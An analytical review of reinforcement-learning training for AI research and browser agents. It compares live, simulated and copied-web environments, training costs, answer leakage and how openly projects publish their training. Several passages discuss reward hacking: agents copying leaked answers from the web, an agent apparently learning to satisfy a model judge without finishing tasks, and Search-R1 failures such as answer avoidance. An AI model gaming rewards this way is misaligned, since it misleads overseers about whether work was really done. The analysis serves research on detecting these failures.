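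Zhou and colleagues give cost as the main reason to avoid live reinforcement learning. Fifty steps of GRPO cost them about $350 in search fees, and they put the equivalent cost of their own recipe at zero. However, the teacher also had to search the live web to produce the examples. At the project's average of 11.2 tool calls per question, 33,000 rollouts would need about 370,000 calls. If each call cost as much as a web search, which *OpenResearcher* prices at $1 per thousand, the total would be about $370, excluding the rollouts that the filter rejected. But other groups can reuse the examples without paying for the searches again.

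## Live web, simulated web and fixed corpora

An agent's reward depends on its tools as well as its decisions. Suppose four of eight rollouts send a good query and get the right answer, while the other four send a poor query and get it wrong. The first four each get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If the search service times out on two of the good queries and those rollouts then guess wrongly, the two remaining successes each get +1.73 and the other six rollouts −0.58. The total advantage of the four good-query rollouts falls from 4 to 2.3, so random failures weaken the training signal for the good query but don't reverse it.

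Failed calls can also bias what the agent learns. If 5% of calls fail at random and one failure ruins a rollout, a rollout has a 23% chance of being ruined with five calls and a 64% chance with 20. Training would then favour short searches even where long ones find more. Retrying each failed call once would lower the risk for 20 calls to about 5% if failures are independent, but it doesn't help during an outage, when they aren't.

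### When the search credits ran out

DR Tulu's main training run had a few such outages, when the project ran out of credits for Google searches. Reward and output length fell, while tool calls rose because the model retried the failed searches. The checkpoint from step 1,900 was still much better than the one from step 1,000, which came just before one of these outages, and Shao and colleagues conclude that their training is somewhat robust to tool errors.

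GRPO's comparison within groups probably helped. An outage affects all eight rollouts on a question, so it lowers the group's average along with each reward, and much of the damage cancels out. The model is still trained on comparisons between reports written without Google results, but a few steps of this are unlikely to undo much learning. The test provides less evidence about scattered failures, which affect only some rollouts in a group. There was also no parallel run without outages, so the size of their effect on training is unknown.

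### Search results that change

Even a working search engine doesn't return the same results every time. Shao and colleagues sent 100 queries to Google and repeated them, in one test almost immediately and in another about a week later.

| | Almost no delay | One week |
|---|---|---|
| Same first result | 88% | 77% |
| Results shared by both top tens | 7.67 | 6.01 |
| Same result at the same rank in the top ten | 5.64 | 2.93 |

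The overlap may be slightly higher than this if the software compared URLs, because it would have counted one page with two URLs as two pages. In a published example, two searches about the spy and novelist E. Howard Hunt both returned his Amazon author page, under different URLs.

DR Tulu's software caches search results so that rollouts sending the same query can get the same results. This makes comparisons within a group fairer, but only for identical queries. Training repeated each question about every five days (70 days divided by 14.5 passes through the data). By then, the results would have changed almost as much as in the one-week test, unless the cache still held the old ones. Keeping cached results longer makes the reward more repeatable, but also makes the "live" web more like a snapshot.

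Small differences early in a rollout can lead to a different answer. When GPT-4.1 answered 300 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA twice with DR Tulu's search setup, its final answers differed on 29.3% of them. This figure combines the effects of changes in search results and randomness in the model's output. A fixed corpus with a deterministic retriever would remove the changes in search results and show how much variation is due to the model's randomness.

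The agent coped well with at least one change of tools. The team trained it with a free web-page reader but tested it with a commercial service. Switching back to the free reader changed the average score by only half a point.

### Alibaba's experiments and final training

Unreliable tools also make failures hard to diagnose. Li and colleagues note in their WebSailor-V2 paper that when an agent trained on the live web does badly, the cause could be the algorithm or the environment. Limits on requests per second also slowed Alibaba's early experiments and made the results less reliable.

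For experiments, Alibaba built a simulated environment from an offline 2024 copy of Wikipedia, with local tools that imitate web search. The team reused its question-writing software to write questions for it, then trained the final agents on the real web with the methods that had worked best.

For the real web, Alibaba put a layer of software between the agent and its tools. It limits request rates, caches results, retries calls that time out and switches to a backup source, such as a second search service, when the first one fails. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* describes this setup as deterministic from the agent's point of view, which seems too strong. A cache doesn't help with a reworded query, and a backup search engine will often return different pages. The agent may get a usable result instead of an error, but two rollouts can still get different results for the same query.

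The report compares the offline Wikipedia to a wind tunnel and supports this with a reward curve that closely matches the one from the real web. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both curves come from the same algorithm, and any working algorithm should produce a steady rise. A wind tunnel is useful if the design that performs better in it also performs better in the air. To test that, the team would have to train with several algorithms in both environments and check whether the algorithms rank the same in each.

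Alibaba also generated training data without working tools by having a model write rollouts from the knowledge in its weights. This avoids search fees and tool failures, but the rollouts contain no real search results. The team used this data, along with data from simulated environments, in the additional training stage before SFT.

### Training on local documents

An agent trained on a fixed corpus may learn habits that suit only that corpus. Wikipedia, for example, has few advertisements, little deliberate spam and usually one main article per subject. An agent trained on it could learn to trust the first relevant page it finds, which is riskier on the open web. Search-R1's original tests couldn't reveal this problem because they used the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia as its training.

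DeepRubric provides a better test because its agent was trained on local documents and tested on the live web. In training, the agent's tools searched a copy of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers. For testing, Zhu and colleagues switched to Google Search, Google Scholar and a service that reads web pages. Reinforcement learning still raised the agent's average score on three report benchmarks by 7.5 points, compared with the 8.3 points that DR Tulu, which trained with live tools, gained in its first 1,900 steps. Most of what the agent learned evidently carried over to the web.

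However, the agent stopped improving early. Zhu and colleagues continued training to step 285, but the DeepResearch Bench score stayed at about 43.6 and the ScholarQA-CS2 score fell from 86.0 at step 140 to 84.6. They attribute this to "corpus saturation", meaning that the policy had learned to exploit the limited evidence in its local documents.

It seems unlikely that the agent ran out of documents. The criteria for all the questions rest on roughly 130,000 passages, while Wikipedia alone has millions of articles. The agent may instead have run out of new questions, since one pass through the training set takes about 140 steps and the plateau came during the second pass. But DR Tulu kept improving over many passes, so repetition alone can't explain the plateau. DR Tulu's changing rubrics and live search results may have helped it. Adding new questions about the same documents would show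 whether the corpus was the limit.

### Which DR Tulu run took 13 times as long?

Zhu and colleagues report a 13-fold saving in GPU-hours, measured against the step-1,900 checkpoint in the November 2025 version of the DR Tulu paper. Measured against the final run in the ICML version, the saving would be 36-fold.

| | DeepRubric | DR Tulu, November 2025 | DR Tulu, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 140 | 1,900 | 4,000 |
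| GPU-hours | 750 | 9,700 | 27,000 |
| Type of GPU | A100 | H100 | H100 |
| GPU-hours relative to DeepRubric | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Passes through the questions | about 1 | 6.8 | 14.5 |
| Average on three benchmarks | 68.3 | 68.2 | 69.8 |

The earlier checkpoint is a reasonable comparison because its average is almost the same as DeepRubric's. The ratio of 36 would be misleading because the final DR Tulu agent scored 1.5 points higher, and DeepRubric showed no sign of reaching that level with more training.

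Zhu and colleagues credit the saving in GPU time to better rewards, but the environment may account for some of it. By step 1,900, DR Tulu had processed about 60,800 groups of rollouts, one group per question in each batch, and DeepRubric about 8,900. This difference accounts for a factor of 6.8 in the saving. The remaining factor of 1.9 comes from the GPU time per group, which was about 9.6 minutes for DR Tulu and 5.1 for DeepRubric, even though DeepRubric used an older type of GPU.

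Better criteria might explain why DeepRubric needed fewer groups, but they are less likely to explain why each group took less time. Less waiting for web services is a plausible reason. Shao and colleagues found that adding GPUs didn't speed up DR Tulu's training because limits on requests to outside services held it back, and local tools avoid most of those limits. Differences in group size or rollout length could also contribute. To measure the effect of the environment, a team would have to train on the same questions and criteria once with local tools and once with live ones.

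### Copied websites

The closest thing to such an experiment used browser agents, which complete tasks by clicking and typing on websites. Wang, Wu and colleagues presented working copies of 153 websites, with 3,518 tasks, in *WebHarbor* (November 2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on 123 of the copies and compared it with OpenWebRL-4B, which a team with several of the same members had trained on 704 live websites. Both agents started from the same fine-tuned model and were trained with the same version of GRPO and the same reward, in which GPT-4.1 judges the final answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

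| Benchmark | After SFT | Trained on live sites | Trained on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live) | 60.2 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 47.0 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| WebArena (self-hosted) | 26.1 | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| WebHarbor test set, checked by a program | 29.1 | 19.7 | 30.0 |
| WebHarbor test set, checked by a model judge | 35.5 | 25.7 | 41.5 |

On the two live benchmarks, the agent trained on copies averaged 75.8 and the one trained on live sites averaged 70.6. The copies of WebVoyager's 15 websites were not in the training set, so the agent hadn't memorized them.

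The software can restore a copied site to its starting state in about seven seconds, which helps because GRPO needs several attempts at the same task. On a live site, the first successful attempt to cancel a booking would leave nothing for the other attempts to cancel. In the team's own tests, bot detection on live sites also stopped about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, and website changes had made about 22% of WebVoyager tasks outdated. During training, a blocked attempt could receive zero reward even if the agent's actions were sensible.

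The comparison doesn't isolate the environment, though, because the tasks differed too. Almost a third of WebHarbor's tasks require logging in, and many involve purchases, bookings or account changes, which live benchmarks rarely include. The comparison also covered only one model size, and the live scores for OpenWebRL-4B come from the paper that introduced it. Those tests excluded attempts that sites blocked, so the two agents may not have faced quite the same tasks. WebArena avoids this problem because it runs on the researchers' own servers. The agent trained on copies led there by 8.4 points, while the one trained on live sites did worse than it had before reinforcement learning.

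The last two rows of the table are less favourable to training on copies. On WebHarbor's own test set, this training raised the score over SFT by 6 points when the model judge did the scoring, but by only 0.9 when programs checked the final answer and the state of the website. The agent may have learned to give answers that look right to a judge when the task isn't done, since a model judge also determined its training reward. The programs may also have rejected valid solutions, which the team acknowledges can happen.

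Local copies of websites make it possible to replace the model judge in training as well. A program can check the copy's database to see, for example, whether the agent cancelled a booking. The team kept the model judge to match OpenWebRL's reward, so this experiment doesn't measure how much a program-based reward would help.

A copy can also make a task too easy. If a search in a copied shop returns only one product that fits the description, the agent has nothing to compare. The instructions for building the copies therefore require at least five near misses per task, such as a shoe in the right size and colour that costs too much. They also require that product names, search snippets and the order of results not reveal the answer. Automatic checks weren't enough to make the copies reliable. In a pilot study of 26 websites, 14 had broken or shallow interactions, and people had to review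 every site, usually in two or three rounds of one to two hours each.

The team also compared four agents on the live WebVoyager sites and on its own copies of those sites. All four scored higher on the copies, by 4.4 to 18.8 points, but their ranking stayed the same. This supports using copies to choose between agents, though with only four agents the rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time. Alibaba's wind-tunnel comparison lacks this kind of evidence, although the evidence here is about finished agents, not training methods.

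Environments for research agents are harder to build because the page an agent needs could be on any website. A team can copy an online shop and its workflows, but a copy of the web would leave out most of it. The practical substitute is a fixed collection of documents, and the questions then have to match what the collection contains.

### Leaked answers

A training question and its answer may both be published on the live web. The Tongyi DeepResearch report, for example, prints the cavalry question with its answer. If another team trained an agent on that question with live search, a rollout could find the report, copy "12th Cavalry Regiment" and receive the full reward. If the other seven rollouts failed, the copied answer would get an advantage of +2.65, and training would encourage the agent to search for the wording of the question instead of the evidence.

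Published rubrics, such as those that came with some of DR Tulu's training questions, create a similar risk for reports. An agent that found the rubric for its question could cover each point without working out what a good report needs.

Shao and colleagues tried to prevent leaks in one of their tests, a set of 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants made from the supplementary data of a published paper. When they tested agents with their own search tools, they blocked all results pointing to the paper or its supplementary files. They couldn't do this for closed agents such as OpenAI's. None of the agents cited the paper, which is reassuring but not conclusive, since an agent can use a page without citing it. The block applied to this test, not to DR Tulu's training.

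A blocklist of addresses covers only pages the researchers know about, so it can miss copies of a dataset on other sites. It also has to apply to search snippets, because a snippet may contain the answer. Removing any result that repeats a long passage from the question would catch more copies, but not paraphrases. A corpus older than the questions is safer. Alibaba's 2024 copy of Wikipedia can't contain a dataset page published in 2025, but it may still contain the facts needed to answer the questions.

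## What the reports disclose and what can be reproduced

Publishing training questions can leak their answers to later agents, but nobody else can repeat the training without the questions. Zhang and colleagues' repository stores CaRR's test questions in encrypted files, which users decrypt before running an evaluation. This should keep the questions out of search results.

To rebuild a reward, an outsider needs the training questions with their answers or rubrics, the formula and its weights, the judge model and its prompt, the training code, and the search environment. A record of failed runs also helps, because the final recipe alone doesn't show which parts were necessary.

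### Open weights and open training

Most of these projects call themselves open, but often they release only the finished model. Of the seven trained agents that Shao and colleagues compared, including their own, six had public weights and evaluation code, but only three had public training code and data. The comparison dates from November 2025, and its entries are the same in the 2026 version of the paper. The table adds CaRR, Fathom-DeepResearch and Step-DeepResearch. "Unclear" means that the paper links to a repository but its account of the training doesn't list what the repository contains.

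| Project | Led by | Training code | Training questions | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | US universities, Google | yes | yes | yes |
| ASearcher | Tsinghua University, Ant Group | yes | yes | yes |
| DR Tulu | US universities, Ai2 | yes | yes, with rubrics | yes |
| CaRR | Tsinghua University | since March 2026 | since January 2026, with criteria | since March 2026 |
| Fathom-DeepResearch | Fractal AI | unclear | first stage | yes |
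| WebThinker | Renmin University | no | no | yes |
| WebExplorer | HKUST, MiniMax | no | no | yes |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Alibaba | no | no | yes |
| Step-DeepResearch | StepFun | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| SFR-DeepResearch | Salesforce | no | no | no |

The entry for Tongyi DeepResearch seems to conflict with Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*, which announces the release of "the model, framework, and complete solutions". Both can be right if "solutions" means the software that runs and tests the agent.

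With open weights, outsiders can test an agent or train it further, as Lv and colleagues did with Tongyi DeepResearch, but they can't work out from the weights which reward produced its behaviour. Tests can also be inexact. When Shao and colleagues tested Tongyi DeepResearch and WebExplorer on reports, they used the official code but replaced the model that summarizes web pages with Qwen3-8B, so the scores are for slightly different systems from the ones the developers built. On DR Tulu's model card, rl-research warns that the agent won't work well without the project's own tool software.

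The date of a comparison matters for CaRR because it was released in stages. Zhang and colleagues released the reward software and training questions on January 11, 2026, the models on March 12 and the training code on March 14. For about nine weeks, outsiders could compute the reward but had no official code for training with it.

### How much of the reward is on paper

Released code can make up for a brief paper, but where the code is missing, the paper has to be complete. Six projects differ widely in how much they document:

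| Project | Formula and weights | Judge in training | Environment | Failed runs described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | complete | none needed | fixed copy of Wikipedia | collapse under GRPO |
| CaRR | complete | named, with software to run it | live web, tool software released | bonus for wrong answers, with scores |
| Fathom-DeepResearch | complete | named, labels defined | live web, services named | padding under GRPO, with scores |
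| DR Tulu | formulas in the paper, further details in the code | named and dated, prompts released | live web, tool software released | several, with scores or curves |
| Step-DeepResearch | in words | StepFun's own model | live tools with cached results | half marks, stacked facts |
| WebSailor-V2 | reward not defined with the algorithm | not named with the algorithm | offline Wikipedia, then live web | format collapse, training on BrowseComp |

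The WebSailor-V2 paper (Li et al.) has the most obvious gap. It gives the training objective and the advantage, both of which depend on the reward R_i, but its description of the algorithm never defines R_i. The reward is probably 0/1 for answer correctness, but the original WebSailor also rewarded format, and the choice affects training. For example, if all eight answers to a question are wrong and one rollout has a broken tag, a 0/1 reward makes every advantage zero, while WebSailor's older reward formula combined with the new advantage gives the malformed rollout −0.0875 and each of the others +0.0125.

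Li and colleagues say they use a leave-one-out strategy, but their formula subtracts the average of the whole group. The two versions differ only by a constant factor.

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* explains the reward's design well but gives no formula for combining the judgments on each criterion. The reward depends on each judgment and its weight, which may be positive or negative. DR Tulu divides by the total positive weight, so a perfect report always scores 1. If Step-DeepResearch only adds up the weighted judgments, a perfect report on a task with 40 equal criteria receives four times the reward of one on a task with ten. Under PPO, tasks with long rubrics could then dominate training.

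StepFun's judge is also hard to rebuild, because it was trained on judgments from a "strong model" that the report doesn't name. The team chose Qwen2.5-32B as its base model partly to make reproduction easier. But the first of the two training stages before SFT used 150 billion tokens, and nine of the 14 kinds of data in those stages came wholly or partly from in-house sources.

DR Tulu gives the formulas for the search, citation and format rewards and refers readers to the code for further details. Reproducing the total reward also requires the exact weight of each part, since the weights can change which report scores higher. For example, if report A has a rubric score of 0.80 and a citation reward of 0.60, and report B has 0.75 and 0.95, then adding the citation reward to the rubric score with a weight of 0.1 puts A ahead by 0.860 to 0.845, while a weight of 0.2 puts B ahead by 0.94 to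 0.92.

Released data can settle other ambiguities. The main text of the DR Tulu paper names GPT-4.1 as the rubric generator, while an appendix names the smaller GPT-4.1-mini for the initial rubrics. The larger model may have written only the evolving ones. A team that uses the released initial rubrics doesn't need to know which model wrote them. The evolving rubrics are harder to reproduce because the generator writes them in response to the policy's reports. A second run would produce different reports and therefore a different reward, even with identical code.

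Singh and colleagues report every constant in Fathom's reward, along with the learning rate, batch size and sampling settings. They also announce the release of the roughly 5,000 questions used in the first stage. The second stage used 5,077 questions from a mixture of datasets, filtered by what the first-stage model could do. A team that retrained the first stage would get a somewhat different model, and therefore a different selection, so it would need the filtered list or the original first-stage model to repeat the second stage exactly.

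### Judges and their prompts

A judge's prompt is part of the reward, and reading it can reveal incentives that don't appear in the reward formula. Under PokeeResearch's published instructions, the judge rejects answers containing "maybe", and under DeepRubric's, near-identical wording counts in favour of a citation. Neither problem could be noticed from the judge model's name alone.

The model behind the prompt can also change. CaRR's scripts use a dated model name for the evaluation judge, gpt-5-chat-2025-08-07, but an undated one for the training judge, "deepseek-chat". A provider can move an undated name to a newer model, so someone who runs the script later may not get DeepSeek-V3.2, the judge in the paper. Users can change the judge's address in the scripts, so a team could use a fixed copy of DeepSeek-V3.2 instead.

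Shao and colleagues identify DR Tulu's judge by a dated model version, but OpenAI could still withdraw that version. Their experiment with Qwen3-8B avoids this risk, since anyone can keep a copy of an open model. In that run, Qwen3-8B both judged the reports and wrote the evolving rubrics. It was given only the final reports when writing the rubrics, because the full rollouts were too long for it. The setup therefore differs from the main run in the rubric writer's input as well as in the choice of model.

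### Companies, universities and countries

Eight projects in the first table have clear entries for both training code and training questions. Four released both and four released neither. Two of the three projects led from the United States released both, as did two of the five led from mainland China or Hong Kong. Eight projects are far too few to show a national difference.

The difference between companies and universities looks larger. Neither of the two projects run by a company alone, Tongyi DeepResearch and SFR-DeepResearch, released its training code or questions, while four of the six led or co-led by a university released both. But if the four projects that did not release both were picked at random from the eight, they would include both company projects 21% of the time. Fathom-DeepResearch also weakens the pattern, because Fractal AI, a company, documented its reward more fully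 than most.

Companies have a plausible reason to withhold training questions and judges, which are expensive to make and useful to competitors. But Google and Ant Group took part in projects that released everything.

### Repeating the results

Search-R1 should be the easiest of these projects to reproduce. Its code and questions are public, its reward needs no judge, and its search tool uses a fixed set of documents. Yet Xu and colleagues' reproduction of the 7B agent fell 0.028 short of the original score, more than twice the margin by which their improved recipe beat it. Small gains from single runs are therefore weak evidence, even in projects that release everything.

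The two later studies that found little or no gain from CaRR's C-GRPO used different questions, so they couldn't settle whether the original GRPO run was unusually weak. CaRR's released code should make that fairly easy to check. Setting the evidence weight α to zero turns the C-GRPO reward into the ordinary 0/1 reward, so a team could train several agents this way on the original questions. The repository's instructions cover only the runs with α = 0.3, so the team would have to change the settings.

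DR Tulu's final run is much harder to reproduce because it took 70 days and 27,000 GPU-hours. The closest thing to a repeat is RubricEM's 600-step baseline, but it used RubricEM's own SFT model, search tool and judge. A more practical test would start from DR Tulu's released SFT model, use Qwen3-8B as the judge and stop at step 1,000, where Shao and colleagues report an average score of 58.3. At the speed of the main run's first 1,900 steps, this would take about 5,100 GPU-hours.

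Some papers give few details to compare a replication against. In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues compare static and evolving rubrics over 2,500 steps, and the gap widens to as much as 2 points. This is better evidence for evolving rubrics than the earlier 650-step comparison, but the paper shows it only as a curve.

### Why silence about reward hacks proves little

Search-R1's training setup has an unusually long list of known failures, including answer avoidance, piled-up think tags and a growing reluctance to abstain. Outside researchers found all three, and the public code and data made their work much easier. Alibaba's later agents have fewer known failures, but that difference is partly due to openness, since outsiders have had far less opportunity to examine their training.

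A report that mentions no reward hack is stronger evidence that the project had none if teams usually report the hacks they have. Suppose half of all projects have a serious reward hack. If teams report only 20% of these hacks, a project that reports none still has a 44% chance of having one (0.4/0.9). If they report 90%, the chance is 9% (0.05/0.55).

The share of reward hacks that get reported is unknown but probably low, because a hack raises the training reward and so looks like success on a graph. If the same judge also scores the benchmarks, as in the first version of PokeeResearch, benchmark results may rise too. Reading rollouts helps, but someone who reads 50 still has a 36% chance of missing a hack that occurs in 2% of rollouts.

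Teams may also fix a problem early and describe only the recipe that worked. Li and colleagues write that they tried "many different algorithms and tricks" for WebSailor-V2, but they don't list them or explain how they failed. Some of those runs may have produced reward hacks, and in others the model may have learned nothing.

Searching papers for the term "reward hacking" is an unreliable way to count cases. Singh and colleagues use it for repeated tool calls that occurred as the reward fell, while Li and colleagues describe a "format collapse" without showing what the output looked like.

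Samples of rollouts from different stages of training, published with their rewards, would be better evidence. DR Tulu's released checkpoints allow a partial check. The citation reward was off from step 650 to step 3,350, and rl-research has published the model at steps 1,000, 1,900 and 4,000. If that reward encourages the agent to copy its sources, copying should decline between the first two checkpoints and be more common again in the last. A program could measure copying by comparing cited passages with the retrieved snippets, without a model judge. With only three checkpoints, though, it would be hard to separate the effect of the citation reward from that of longer training.
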